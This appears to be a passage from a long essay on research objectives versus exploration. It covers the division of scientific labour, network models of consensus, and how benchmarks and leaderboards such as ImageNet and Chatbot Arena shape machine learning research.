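Goodyear's accident is poor evidence against objectives, since he probably would have missed its importance if he hadn't been working on the problem for so long. Yaqub concludes that serendipity doesn't necessarily weaken the case for targeted research. A definite question can also make a surprise easier to recognise. The scientists who discovered nuclear fission were testing whether uranium produces radium when bombarded with neutrons, and they got an unexpected answer.

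### Programmes that reached their targets

The discovery of fission was unplanned, but the US government set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build an atomic bomb, and the project tested one in July 1945. President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and announced in 2003 that it had essentially finished.

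DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded in a contest with a fixed objective. Since 1994, entrants in the contest, called CASP, have regularly tried to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020, most of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

Stanley and Lehman can reply that the stepping stones for these goals were already in place. Physicists understood the principle of a chain reaction before the Manhattan Project began. In 1977, Frederick Sanger published a practical way to read DNA. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had collected over five decades, mostly for other reasons.

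"In place" is too strong for Apollo, however. When Kennedy set the goal, the United States had 15 minutes' experience of human spaceflight, and nobody docked two spacecraft until 1966. But NASA had a good idea of which steps were missing, and it ran the Gemini programme to practise several of them. The Manhattan Project's leaders couldn't foresee all of its steps. They paid for several ways of making bomb material because nobody knew which would work, and in 1944 they had to abandon their first design for a plutonium bomb. Both programmes had a fixed target but no fixed path, as AgentDiscover does with its fixed evaluator. A better version of the reply is that planning works when people can name most of the missing steps, even if there are many.

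That version can be tested, but only if somebody lists the missing steps before the work starts. Otherwise, anyone can decide afterwards that a successful goal was close or that a failed one was too ambitious. In a proper test, specialists would list what each new programme lacked and which parts had already been demonstrated. Researchers would then follow all the programmes, including those that failed, to see whether the lists had predicted the results.

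In 1971 President Nixon called for an effort against cancer like those that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon, and some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. The biologist Sol Spiegelman objected that this was like attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. He was right about the timetable, and the campaign's failure to meet it shows that specialists can sometimes tell in advance that important steps are missing. But people remember his remark because it turned out to be right, so we would need a record of many such forecasts to judge how reliable they are.

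### Who should choose the goals

The dispute over planning in science is much older than novelty search. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal argued that society should organise research to meet human needs and spend far more on it. The chemist Michael Polanyi thought central direction would cripple science, and he helped found the Society for Freedom in Science to oppose it. In "The Republic of Science" (1962), he compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle, each watching what the others do and looking for the next piece to add. He argued that if one person directed every move, the group could do little more than that person alone.

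Polanyi defended scientists' right to choose their own problems, which is compatible with each of them pursuing an objective. He also thought scientists should use their shared standards to decide which work deserved support. Stanley and Lehman put less trust in agreement among experts, and suggest funding some proposals on which experts sharply disagree.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding life scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit organisation, chooses "people, not projects". It typically appoints researchers for five years, usually renews the appointment at least once, and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, pays for specific projects with defined results, usually for three to five years, and is less forgiving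 of failure when grants come up for renewal.

The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still needed grants from NIH or other funders. They excluded people who had no close match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and measured how each group's work changed after the appointments.

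By this estimate, HHMI support led to 39 per cent more papers, 55 per cent more among the most-cited 5 per cent in the field, and nearly twice as many among the top 1 per cent. The HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. The subjects of their papers changed more. Their output pulled ahead only four or five years after appointment, so a review after three years would probably have missed the benefit.

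HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, and it may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. It also gave them generous budgets, and its scientists published no more papers per dollar than the NIH group. Even if the funding caused the improvement, HHMI offered longer deadlines, better feedback and more freedom all at once, so the study can't separate their effects. The study also didn't compare scientists who had objectives with scientists who had none.

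Azoulay and colleagues begin with a story that illustrates this last point, though they acknowledge it may not be typical. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work that followed. He had an ambitious objective from the start, and he reached it because he ignored the reviewers' advice.

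## How a research community divides its effort, and agrees too early

NIH's reviewers may have been right that Capecchi's third project was a long shot, but a long shot can be worth somebody's time if most other researchers are working on safer projects. When everyone backs the approach that looks best, the community may never learn that another was better. Researchers reach a premature consensus when they settle on one approach before testing the alternatives enough to know which is best. Philosophers of science have built mathematical models to work out when this happens and what might prevent it.

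### Six researchers and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method is more likely to work, so everyone uses it. But only model building could have revealed this structure, so the chemists still haven't found it.

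To see what the chemists lose, suppose there are six of them. If n chemists use X-rays, they find the structure with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). If n build models, the probability is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). Each extra person on a method adds half as much to its chance of success as the one before. The two methods succeed or fail independently in this example, whereas Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that they couldn't both work.

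| X-ray chemists | Model builders | Chance X-rays work | Chance models work | Chance the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.788 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.250 | 0.831 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.844 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.700 | 0.438 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.600 | 0.469 | 0.788 |

The best split is four chemists on X-ray work and two building models, which raises the group's chance of success from 0.79 to 0.84. The last two X-ray chemists were adding less than 0.04 to that method's chance.

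However, a chemist who only wants to use a successful method has no reason to switch to building models. If the other five use X-rays, joining them gives a 0.79 chance of success, while building models alone gives a 0.25 chance. If all six make this sensible choice, the group does worse than it would with the split.

Kitcher argues that the conflict remains even if scientists can believe one theory while working on another. A scientist who only wants to reach the truth personally should work on the theory that seems most likely to be true. Working on a less likely theory makes sense only when they consider what everyone else is doing.

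Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks their persistence helped geology, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

### Credit for being first

Kitcher suggests that ambition can lead chemists to divide their effort well when good judgment fails to. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. A chemist's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. With all six on X-rays, each has a chance of about 0.13, and anyone who switches to models raises it to 0.25. A second chemist who switches then raises their chance from 0.155 to 0.188.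 With four on X-rays and two on models, all six have a chance of 0.188 and anyone who switches does worse, so six people who care only about the prize end up with the best split.

The match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores what happens to the prize if both methods succeed. If each method were equally likely to finish first in that case, the second model builder would do better to go back to X-rays. The group would then settle at five people on X-rays and one on model building, with a 0.83 chance of success, which is still better than having all six on X-rays.

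Science has a reward much like this prize. The first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, which sociologists call the priority rule. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that this rule encourages scientists to divide their labour efficiently. A reward for coming first gives them a reason to consider how crowded an approach is as well as how promising it is, and this is useful because finding the structure of a molecule a second time adds little.

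Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that Strevens assumes the first result will hold up when others repeat the work. The priority rule discourages people from checking, since they get little or no credit for coming second. Kitcher's model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone can tell at once whether an answer is correct. That is reasonable for a proof that a program can verify, but much less so for a drug trial.

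Incentives can also fail when a method needs many people to make much progress, as Kitcher shows with a second formula. Suppose 20 chemists are using X-rays with a 0.8 chance of success, so each has a 0.04 chance of the prize. Model building needs eight people to reach its full chance of 0.5, and the first few add little. With a fraction x of those eight people, its chance is 0.5 × (3x² − 2x³). One person working alone has a chance of only 0.02, so nobody switches to model building. But a laboratory of four would have a 0.25 chance, or about 0.06 for each member, and would gain by switching together. Kitcher therefore sees some value in laboratory directors who can redirect a whole team.

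Both of Kitcher's calculations assume that researchers know how promising each method is. He defends this as a simplified version of the rough judgments they make in practice, such as noticing that a method is overcrowded. But researchers can often learn how good a method is only by using it, and what they learn affects what they and their colleagues try next.

### How shared results can end a search

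The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this kind of learning in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, using a model that two economists had devised. Rosenstock, O’Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with doctors who have two drugs to choose from. Drug A cures half of all patients, as everyone knows. Drug B is new, and the doctors don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. In fact it is better. The simulation then repeats these steps:

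1. Each doctor has a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is the better drug. The starting beliefs are random.
2. Doctors whose belief is above 0.5 give B to a batch of patients, and the rest give A.
3. Doctors see their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.
4. They all update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

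The run ends when every doctor is almost certain that B is better, or when every doctor has gone back to A. In the second case the mistake is permanent, because nobody is collecting data on B any more.

For example, suppose B cures either 60 or 40 per cent of patients, and a doctor thinks the probability that it is the better drug is 0.6. The doctor treats ten patients with B and cures four. This result is (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as likely if B is the worse drug, so the doctor's probability falls to 0.4 and the doctor switches to A. But even if B really cures 60 per cent of patients, it will cure four or fewer out of ten about 17 per cent of the time.

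Now suppose four doctors all start at 0.6 and each treats ten patients with B, the better drug. If they don't share results, the chance that all four give up on B after the first round is about 1 in 1,300. If they do share, they all judge B on the same 40 patients, so they either all give up or all continue. The larger sample reduces each doctor's chance of giving up to about 7 per cent, but that is now also the chance that all four give up, which is much higher than before.

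Doctors also need some contact with each other, because one who gave up on B in total isolation would never hear that it was working elsewhere. Zollman compared a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results, with a cycle, in which each person sees those of only two neighbours. He also simulated every possible network of six people. People in networks with more links agreed faster but were more likely to agree on the wrong option.

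In later work, Zollman argued that communities benefit from transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for the community to find the best option and then ends. Sparse networks can produce it, and so can researchers who start with strong opinions that take a lot of evidence to change. Combining the two can delay agreement too long. Some simulated communities that were both stubborn and poorly connected had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Both methods work only if the researchers disagree at the start, which is a reasonable assumption for people but less so for several copies of one AI model.

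### The case of stomach ulcers

Zollman's historical example is peptic ulcer disease. In the late nineteenth century, some researchers suspected bacteria and others suspected stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomach in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant species well. For the next two decades few people looked for bacteria, and doctors treated ulcers by controlling acid. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979. He and Barry Marshall later showed that these bacteria cause most ulcers, and the two won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman thinks a careful but mistaken study persuaded too many people at once.

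*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) tested this account by analysing the text of medical papers from before and after Palmer's study. It found that researchers had already dropped the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published, so the wide circulation of his result can't have been the reason they gave up on bacteria too soon. The paper also argues that other examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find in the history of science. Zollman's mechanism therefore remains possible in principle but lacks a clear historical case.

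### How narrow the effect is

Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations with different settings, at least 10,000 times for each. In the original, drug A cured 50 per cent of patients and drug B cured 50.1 per cent. That difference is one extra cure per 1,000 patients, while chance alone typically changes the number of cures in a batch that size by about 16. With six researchers and batches of 1,000, the cycle's advantage over the complete network shrank to about 2 percentage points when B cured 51 per cent, and effectively disappeared when B cured 53 per cent.

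The shape of the network also made less difference to accuracy in larger communities. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference between the drugs, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle in all of them. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977. Few medical researchers would wait about 100 times as long to improve accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

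So sparse networks help only when a small group has little data and the options are almost equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a community can't know beforehand whether it is in this position, because it is still trying to find out how much the options differ. They also argue that some other remedy, such as collecting more data, is always better than cutting links. But they accept that transient diversity is valuable, since it helped across many versions of the model.

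The effect also depends on the assumption that researchers test only the option they currently think best. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a later model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman that relaxes this assumption. Simulated researchers who tried the other option 5 per cent of the time earned more on average in the cycle than in the complete network, but those who tried it 35 per cent of the time earned more in the complete network. If somebody is always testing the unpopular option, unlucky results can't eliminate it for good, and the group can share everything it learns.

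Each researcher would rather leave the checking to someone else. A funder can counter this by reserving a small part of its budget for approaches that most experts rate lower, or by choosing among good proposals by lottery. It can also give long grants to laboratories that keep a less popular approach going. These measures preserve variety without hiding results from anyone, so they are more attractive than limiting communication.

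Temporary isolation can still be useful when teams need to check one another's results. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced the first image of a black hole, each made their own image before comparing them. If they had talked earlier, the agreement between their images would have been weaker evidence that the images were accurate.

Variety also has drawbacks. A long disagreement over which drug is better harms the patients who receive the worse one, and companies can exploit a scientific dispute to delay regulation, as tobacco firms did. A community therefore needs its disagreements to end once the evidence is good enough.

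In Zollman's model, each drug has a fixed success rate and trying one never leads to a third, so the only reason to keep testing an unpopular drug is that it may be better than it looks. Stanley and Lehman would keep some approaches that are as poor as they look, because they may be stepping stones to something else. Zollman's model can't represent this because it has no space of approaches to explore.

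### Followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, built such a space from a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square represents an approach to a research topic, which combines questions, instruments, methods and background theories. The square's height represents how important the things researchers would learn from that approach are. Most of the grid is flat, with a height of zero, except for two smooth hills. Simulated researchers start on the flat ground and can see only the area around them.

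Weisberg and Muldoon compared several rules for moving. Followers look at the eight surrounding squares and move to one that somebody has already visited if it is higher than their own. Otherwise they try an unvisited square. Mavericks prefer unvisited squares and turn back when the ground starts to fall. The mavericks' rule resembles the mixed rewards that worked well in the robot mazes, because it uses both novelty and height.

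Mavericks did far better than followers. Ten mavericks found both summits in 99 per cent of runs, after 80 rounds on average, while ten followers never found both. With 400 researchers, mavericks explored 90 per cent of the squares on the hills within 200 rounds, but followers had explored only 17 per cent after 1,000. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share explored to 28 per cent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that the mavericks had led the followers to explore more. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they thought the best community would have a few mavericks and many followers.

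*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reports a mistake in the program behind these results. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher than their own, but the code also let them move to one of equal height. On flat ground, a follower would step onto a new square and then step back, because the square it had just left was equally high. Most followers spent the whole simulation going back and forth between two squares.

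Alexander and colleagues corrected the code and counted each group's discoveries separately. A hundred followers now explored 23 per cent of the squares on the hills, up from about 7 per cent with the original code. When 50 mavericks joined them, the followers' own share fell to 21 per cent. The mavericks made discoveries themselves but did not help the followers make more.

The baseline was faulty too. Weisberg and Muldoon compared both groups with researchers who worked independently, but on flat ground the code left them motionless 98 per cent of the time. In successful runs, ten of these independent researchers took 6,075 rounds on average to find both summits. Alexander and colleagues replaced them with researchers who wandered at random until they reached a hill and then climbed it, which cut the time to 249 rounds.

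Mavericks still beat random wandering, so the corrected model supports avoiding approaches that others have already tried. It doesn't support mixing mavericks with followers, except perhaps to save money. *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (Thoma, 2014) argues that Weisberg and Muldoon's results imply that everyone should be a maverick, and attributes this to implausible features of their model. One is that researchers can move only to neighbouring squares, whereas real scientists can read about distant work and take up something different. An earlier draft by Thoma found that dividing the labour failed to help only when researchers were confined to such local moves.

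In Thoma's own model, some scientists look for new areas and others develop the areas that look fruitful. This mix helps as long as scientists aren't too inflexible about changing topic or too ignorant of work unlike their own, and it helps more when they are more flexible and better informed. Researchers in this model therefore need to know more about what others are doing, which is nearly the opposite of the advice people have drawn from Zollman. The models differ because Zollman's researchers use the information to choose one of two known options, and so tend to make the same choice, while Thoma's can use it to find areas that others have not yet explored.

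Alexander and colleagues also tested rugged landscapes with many peaks. Learning from others helped on these only in particular circumstances, which depended on features of the landscape that researchers may be unable to know.

### Experiments with people

Simulated researchers follow whatever rule the programmer gives them, so several groups of psychologists and social scientists have tested how people behave. In *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups* (2008), Winter Mason, Andrew Jones and Robert Goldstone asked volunteers to guess numbers. A hidden formula scored each guess, and the volunteers could see the guesses and scores of their network neighbours. Groups tended to converge on similar answers even when another answer was equally good. Networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed little exploration, while networks made up of local clusters did better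 when the group had to search widely.

*Collaborative Learning in Networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) found the opposite on a problem designed to favour slow communication. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people searched a map for the best place to drill for oil. Every player could see the results of three others, but in some networks information could reach the whole group in fewer steps. Groups in these faster networks scored higher. Mason and Watts attribute the result to people choosing differently between copying and exploring depending on their network. Simulations that give everyone a fixed rule can't capture this. Since all players had the same number of neighbours, the experiment shows that fast communication can help, but not that more links help.

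The result may depend on whether the best answer is a single point to find or something that people have to assemble. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd had groups of six develop remedies for an imaginary virus by combining ingredients. The most complex remedies required innovations from different lines of development. When all six could see one another's work, they copied whoever was doing best, and the variety of solutions fell sharply. Partly separated groups pursued more lines and produced complex solutions that the fully connected groups never reached. Of these experiments, this one is closest to Stanley and Lehman's argument, because the groups needed stepping stones that were not the best remedies available at the time. But Derex and Boyd designed the task so that combining separate lines would produce better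 remedies, and it is still unknown how often real research problems have that structure.

Groups may be able to get the benefits of both isolation and contact by alternating between them. In *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (2018), Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of points on a map. Some participants always saw their partners' solutions, some never did, and some saw them only occasionally. Groups in constant contact had better solutions on average than people working alone, but found the best possible route less often. Groups with occasional contact had a high average and found the best route about as often as people working alone. Even without copying anyone, participants tried fewer new routes when the software saved their own best route and let them reload it, though their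 average improved.

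## How benchmarks steer machine learning research

Machine learning researchers publish scores on the same benchmarks, so they can see one another's results as soon as they appear. A benchmark is a shared task with fixed data and a score, used to compare methods. A program can usually compute the score, which makes the benchmark a checkable target. Much of the field has organised itself around such targets since the late 1980s, and the field's history is probably the largest trial of fixed objectives in human research, although it has no control group.

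### How a score becomes a research agenda

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes four components of a benchmark, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as an example. The problem is to name each digit. The dataset has one part for training a model and another, the test set, for evaluating it. The metric is the share of test digits the model gets right, and a public leaderboard ranks the models.

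A team that tops the leaderboard can publish its result, and publications bring jobs and funding. Other teams start their next project from the winning method because that is the easiest way to beat it. The method improves further as more people work on it, so the next record is likely to come from it too.

This loop can exclude a method that starts with low scores but improves quickly. Suppose a new method scores 4 points below the record and gains 1.5 points with each project, while the record rises by 0.5 points in the same time. The new method takes the lead on the fifth project, but its developers may give up before then because they have no record to report from the first four.

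### The case for benchmarks

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this system to a funding crisis. In the 1970s and early 1980s, AI researchers had many theories and no agreed way to choose between them, and government funders lost patience. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate program would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. This arrangement became known as the common task framework.

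The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. One used rules written by experts, and the other used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for estimating which words best explain a sound. The statistical program won narrowly, although linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". It won clearly the next year, when five more teams competed. The contests scored programs by counting correct words, a crude measure that ignored meaning and grammar, but the results settled a dispute that had lasted for years.

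Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes the recent rapid progress in machine learning to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and competing on defined challenges. Together, these produce what Donoho calls "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher who hears about a new result can rerun it within minutes, change something and see whether the score rises.

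Sharing data, sharing code and setting a common challenge each contribute something the others can't. Researchers who share data and code but have no challenge lack a common task to improve on. In Netflix's contest to improve its film recommendations, teams had data and a challenge but did not have to share their code, so they couldn't build directly on one another's work. Clinical researchers can often share code and a task but not patients' records. Donoho argues that fields with all three practices progress fastest. But machine learning also had far more money and computing power than most fields, so comparing it with them can't isolate the effect of the practices.

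Image recognition is the standard success story. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program could make five guesses about each photograph, and it failed if none was right. The winner failed on about 28 per cent of photographs in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet failed on 15 per cent, and by 2017 the winner failed on just over 2 per cent.

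Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet's design closely resembled a network from 1989. AlexNet's developers had found a way to train a much larger version on graphics cards. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and that it took striking results on a familiar benchmark to change minds. A benchmark can therefore rescue an approach that most experts have given up on, because the score doesn't depend on their opinion, but Mario Capecchi's reviewers had no such test.

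Benchmarks also helped language models advance. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind most later language models, and showed that it beat earlier systems on standard translation tests. They were trying to improve translation, and their results led other researchers to adopt a design that proved useful for much else. This fits Stanley and Lehman's view that objectives work when they are one stepping stone away, but it also shows that a field can collect stepping stones by pursuing a series of nearby targets.

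### Overfitting to the test

Statisticians traditionally advise researchers to keep test data locked away and use it once. If thousands of teams keep choosing whatever does best on the same test set, they may overfit to it, selecting methods that suit those particular examples but do worse on new ones. Machine learning researchers ignored the advice and put their test sets online. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that benchmarks run this way worked even though they shouldn't have.

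Large test sets are part of the reason. ImageNet researchers usually report accuracy on 50,000 images. For a model that is right 75 per cent of the time, luck typically moves the score by about 0.2 percentage points. If 1,000 models were equally good and their luck was independent, the best score would be only about 0.6 points too high. Researchers who use each score to design the next model could in principle overfit much more, so an experiment was needed to find out how much they did.

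In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested existing models on new test sets. They built these sets by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, collecting photographs from the same website and asking paid workers whether each photograph matched its label. On the set they matched most carefully to the original, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

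However, the ranking of the models hardly changed. If researchers had been overfitting to the old test set, the newest models' scores should have fallen the most, because those models were developed after the set had been reused the most. Instead, each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one, so the progress was real even though the scores were lower.

Accuracy more likely fell because the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues made three new test sets, which differed in how often workers had accepted the labels.

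| New test set | Average share of workers who accepted the label | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 73% | −12 points |
| Images that at least 70% of workers accepted | 85% | −3 points |
| Images with the highest acceptance | 93% | +2 points |

In 2020 Engstrom and colleagues found a flaw in the matching. Only a few workers had judged each image, so some images had high acceptance rates by luck and were harder than they seemed. After correcting for this, they attributed all but about 3.6 points of the average fall to the difference in difficulty. Other researchers have suggested that rankings survive reuse partly because models tend to make the same mistakes, so one model is less likely to beat another by luck.

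That reassurance applies to models whose scores differ by several points. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above scores, cites evidence that small reported gains can disappear when researchers change the test set or the random numbers used in training. Language models present another difficulty because their training text may include the test questions or a great deal about the task.

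The research group Epoch AI checked for this with a video game, Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent of runs at the game's hardest setting. Models had nearly a decade of writing about the game to learn from, so the researchers also tried its sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35 per cent of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the first game's. The two figures therefore can't be compared directly, but the model clearly wasn't relying only on writing about the first game.

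### A score that misses what people want

A model can score just as well on fresh test questions and still fail to do what its users need. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes how a proxy stops working when people make it their target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

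Suppose users rate chatbots, and at first the more accurate chatbots get higher ratings. A developer then has ten weeks to raise its chatbot's rating. Each week spent on accuracy adds 2 points, and each week spent on layout and a friendlier tone adds 5, so the developer can gain 20 points by spending all ten weeks on accuracy or 50 by spending them on style. If every developer chooses style, ratings rise without any improvement in accuracy. Collecting ratings from more users wouldn't fix this, because it would only reduce the random error in the ratings.

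Chatbot Arena ranks language models using ratings based on users' votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that hiding the names keeps users from favouring a brand, but warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could also test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of its votes. In tests on the live site, submitting several versions also raised the best score, even when the versions were identical or nearly so. The site's operators disputed parts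 of the analysis and said they had publicly disclosed their policy on private testing.

Luck accounts for some of this advantage. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating is typically off by about 6 points, so the best of ten identical versions would score about 10 points too high. Luck alone would produce a 100-point gain only if each version had received about 30 votes. A gain that large therefore usually requires versions that differ in how much voters like them. By choosing among such versions, a company adapts its model to the voters' taste, which may differ from what its customers want.

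These two sources of advantage need different remedies. Publishing every score, or retesting the winner with new votes, removes the advantage due to luck. Correcting for voters' preference for answers that merely look good requires comparing the votes with a separate measure of what people need, such as whether the answers were true.

### A narrower choice of questions

A benchmark can rank methods correctly and measure exactly what people want from one task, while drawing researchers away from other tasks. Testing on new data reveals overfitting but not neglected questions, and researchers have measured this shift in attention only indirectly.

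The best figures are for datasets. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined which datasets research communities used from 2015 to 2020. Koch (2023), in *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*, gives the sample size as 43,140 papers. The 2021 paper measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every dataset is used equally and approaches 1 if a single dataset gets nearly all the use. For example, if one of five datasets has 80 uses and the others have 5 each, the coefficient is 0.6.

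Koch and colleagues found that communities working on the same task concentrated on fewer datasets over time and often borrowed datasets built for other tasks. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses, and the Gini coefficient across institutions had risen above 0.8. Language researchers were a partial exception, since they made more datasets of their own.

Concentrating on a few datasets has some benefits. If every team used its own data, nobody could compare results, and Donoho's rapid cycle of copying and improving would stop. Researchers can also use one dataset to study many questions. They have used ImageNet for work on training speed, compression and many other things. But the people who build popular datasets, most of whom work at a few universities and companies, decide what counts as success for everyone who uses the data.

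Koch and Peterson estimated how many papers appeared on each major machine learning approach from 1993 to 2018. After 2013, work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, grew very rapidly. Work on rivals such as support vector machines and Bayesian models stayed roughly level, so their share of the growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture and blame it partly on benchmarks, because when a paper's importance depends on a record score, the safest career choice is to slightly improve the leading method.

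The history of benchmarks suggests that they can't have caused this monoculture alone. From the late 1980s to about 2012, the field used benchmarks and still had several competing families of methods, each popular at different times. Journals also asked for theory and for graphs showing how much data a method needed. The monoculture emerged when large datasets and graphics cards gave neural networks an advantage that grew with spending, and when companies that could afford to spend became dominant. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds a feedback effect. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and these networks are so hard to interpret that researchers have little besides their scores to judge them by.

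In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost out to other methods for decades because ordinary processors ran them slowly. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did similar work with two cores and four graphics cards. Hooker's more recent example is capsule networks, an alternative design whose operations ran poorly on the chips that suited standard networks.

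Leaderboards can favor methods that suit current chips. Suppose a new method needs half as much arithmetic as the leading one, but current chips perform its operations at a twentieth of the speed. It takes ten times as long to train, so its developers can test only a tenth as many versions in the same time and will probably report a lower score. Chip makers then see little demand for the method and have no reason to support it.

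Hooker's argument has the same weakness as collections of lucky discoveries, since neural networks serve as an example only because they eventually won. Some ideas that ran slowly were also bad, and nobody can tell which without building equipment suited to them. Donoho gives a more specific counterfactual. He cites later work on other designs that were easier to explain, needed far less computation, and could have matched AlexNet's improvement in 2012. Donoho thinks that if one of them had entered the contest, it might have attracted the investment that deep learning received. That is possible, but matching AlexNet's score doesn't show that a design would have kept improving as people spent a million times more on it.

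The narrowing may also have been justified. A community should stop dividing its effort once it knows which option is best, and deep learning went on to solve problems that its rivals had not. Koch and Peterson concede that the field's success challenges the belief that science needs free, exploratory research, since the greatest advances came after researchers let outsiders set their tasks. But they also note that large networks are hard to explain, use a great deal of electricity, and need far more examples than a person does.

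These studies counted datasets and methods, not research questions, and they had no comparable field without benchmarks. Speech researchers adopted benchmarks earlier than vision researchers did, so a better test would classify the questions researchers studied in each area before and after the change, and check whether the range shrank faster than in areas that had not yet changed. For now, there is good evidence for fewer datasets and one dominant method, but the claim that benchmarks caused researchers to neglect valuable questions is mostly an inference from their incentives.

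### Benchmarks that last for months

ImageNet guided vision research for most of a decade, but in 2026 a benchmark can go from hard to nearly solved in about a year. The best score on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent for the model released in September 2026, along with 99.9 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and a perfect score on ExploitBench. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, leading models went from struggling to beat the game Slay the Spire on its basic setting to winning over 90 per cent of runs.

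A benchmark no longer shows which changes are improvements once every leading model scores close to 100 per cent on it. Researchers then have to write a harder one, often in a hurry. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026 and could verify only one. It judged three to be flawed and found too little information to assess the other four.

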